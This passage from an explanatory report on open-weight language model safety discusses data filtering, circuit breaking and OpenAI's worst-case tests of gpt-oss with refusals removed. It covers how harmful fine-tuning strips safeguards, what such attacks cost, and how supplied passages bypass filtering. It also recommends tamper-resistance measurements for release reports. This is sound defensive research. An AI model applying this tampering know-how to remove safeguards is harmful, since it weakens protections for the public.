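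The filtered models remained substantially resistant after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues describe this as more than ten times the resistance of existing defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal responses to harmful material.

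As with the retrained image classifiers, this resistance comes from missing knowledge and does not require a loss barrier. Overcoming it may still be inexpensive, since each attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. Casper and colleagues note that attacks with thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars, and that it is unclear how much the need to find suitable training data would hinder attackers.

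Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested the models with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using such passages, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. The practical risk depends on how easily people can find the information and how much help they need to apply it. If they can find it with a simple web search, the model may add little.

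Refusal training covers a wider range of requests than data filtering. It can teach a model not to write threats or abuse, which require no specialist knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering can remove knowledge of a whole technical field but doesn't durably protect against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Offensive hacking knowledge is also hard to filter out without weakening defensive security skills. Filtering is therefore more durable when the danger depends on knowledge that can be separated from what legitimate uses need, but it doesn't replace refusal training.

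The experiment also does not show how well filtering works in much larger models. The unfiltered model reached only about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, and none of the models had chat training. A more capable model might infer missing facts from the documents that remain.

### Testing a model without its refusals

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that someone could remove the refusals and tested how dangerous the resulting model would be. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They made a version of gpt-oss-120b that refused almost no unsafe requests but kept its general abilities, then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

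The hypothetical attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Such an attacker is much more capable than someone with ten harmful examples. Testing only the released model can be misleading. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after further training it exceeded the expert baseline.

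Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss model with OpenAI's closed o3 model and with other open-weight models. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. In tests with SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. The team had not fine-tuned the other open models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them.

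OpenAI's internal threshold classifies a model's biological risk as "High" if the model can meaningfully help novices create known threats. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered models did not reach "High" in biology or cybersecurity.

This conclusion doesn't depend on durable refusals, which makes it more useful than a refusal rate. But it applies only to the training methods and tools of 2025. If better methods later extract more ability from the same weights, OpenAI can't withdraw the model. The approach also doesn't help when a model's worst-case abilities are already too dangerous. The developer would need a safeguard that survives tampering, or would have to restrict access.

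Wallace and colleagues found no clear benefit from filtering in gpt-oss. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half, yet the model's biology scores were in line with those of o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. This is compatible with the results of *Deep Ignorance*, which tried to filter out the relevant documents altogether, because a model can still learn a fact that appears half as often.

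### What developers claimed in 2026

Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of the ten most downloaded language model families released between January and October 2025. The documentation for six families mentioned curating data for safety. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only gpt-oss came with published tampering tests. Developers may have done work they didn't report, but buyers and regulators can't rely on undisclosed tests.

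No major developer appears to have claimed that an open-weight model released in 2026 durably resists harmful fine-tuning. Thinking Machines released the open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study of worst-case abilities. NVIDIA, which hosts the model, also lists tests of versions with suppressed refusals. Thinking Machines concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It calls the removal of dangerous specialist abilities "an active research question rather than an established solution".

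The Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first had vetted security partners test the model, then offered wider access through its servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) use this release as an example in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from Concordia AI and Z.AI. They recommend that risk estimates reflect uncertainty about whether safeguards will survive further training. Staged access lets a developer find problems while it can still delay publication, but it doesn't make the published weights harder to change.

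OpenAI and Thinking Machines both compared their models with those already available. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already public. But over many releases, the comparison can allow a large total increase in risk. If each of ten models scores three points above the last on a dangerous-ability test, the tenth is 30 points above the starting level, even though every step looked small. For this reason, Tse and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing the cumulative trend.

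### Landscape measurements in a release report

Some measurements of the loss landscape would make these reports more informative. The most useful are taken along actual fine-tuning runs, because those runs show the directions in which safeguards fail.

| Measurement | What it can show | Mistaken conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and ability throughout many fine-tuning runs | The least effort that produced a harmful and capable model | Resistance to every other kind of tampering |
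| Loss on harmful answers during those runs | Whether a defence causes a delay, a plateau or unstable training | An early jump or plateau will stop every attacker |
| Three losses on the line to a harmful version (general text, refusals, harmful answers) | Whether mixtures still write well and where refusals weaken | A barrier on that line blocks all other paths |
| Curvature near the released model | Which changes affect the loss most strongly | High curvature permanently prevents fine-tuning |
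| Refusals after random changes to the weights | Tolerance of undirected damage | Tolerance of harmful fine-tuning |

Random-noise tests are the most likely to give developers false confidence, because they are simple to run and the results can look impressive. Qwen2.5-7B tolerated random changes far larger than the adversarial fine-tuning changes that made it unsafe, so a report that gave only the noise result would suggest a margin of safety against such fine-tuning that the model doesn't have.

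A high starting loss on harmful answers, like the one RepNoise produced, can mislead in a similar way. Developers should therefore publish the whole loss curve for several step sizes and random seeds, with the harm score and general ability at each stage. The headline result should report the strongest attack, because an attacker can discard failed attempts.

Even many failed attacks support only a limited promise. If 40 independent attack runs with randomly chosen settings all fail, the success rate for such runs could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who learns from each failure may succeed more often than one who chooses settings at random. The tests also need to cover attacks that don't involve training, since *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal states with far fewer resources.

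A developer could honestly promise that no attack in a specified set, within a stated budget and number of attempts, raised the harm score above a given level while preserving most of the model's ability. For current open-weight models, that statement should appear beside the results for a version without refusals, because an attacker can expect to obtain that version.
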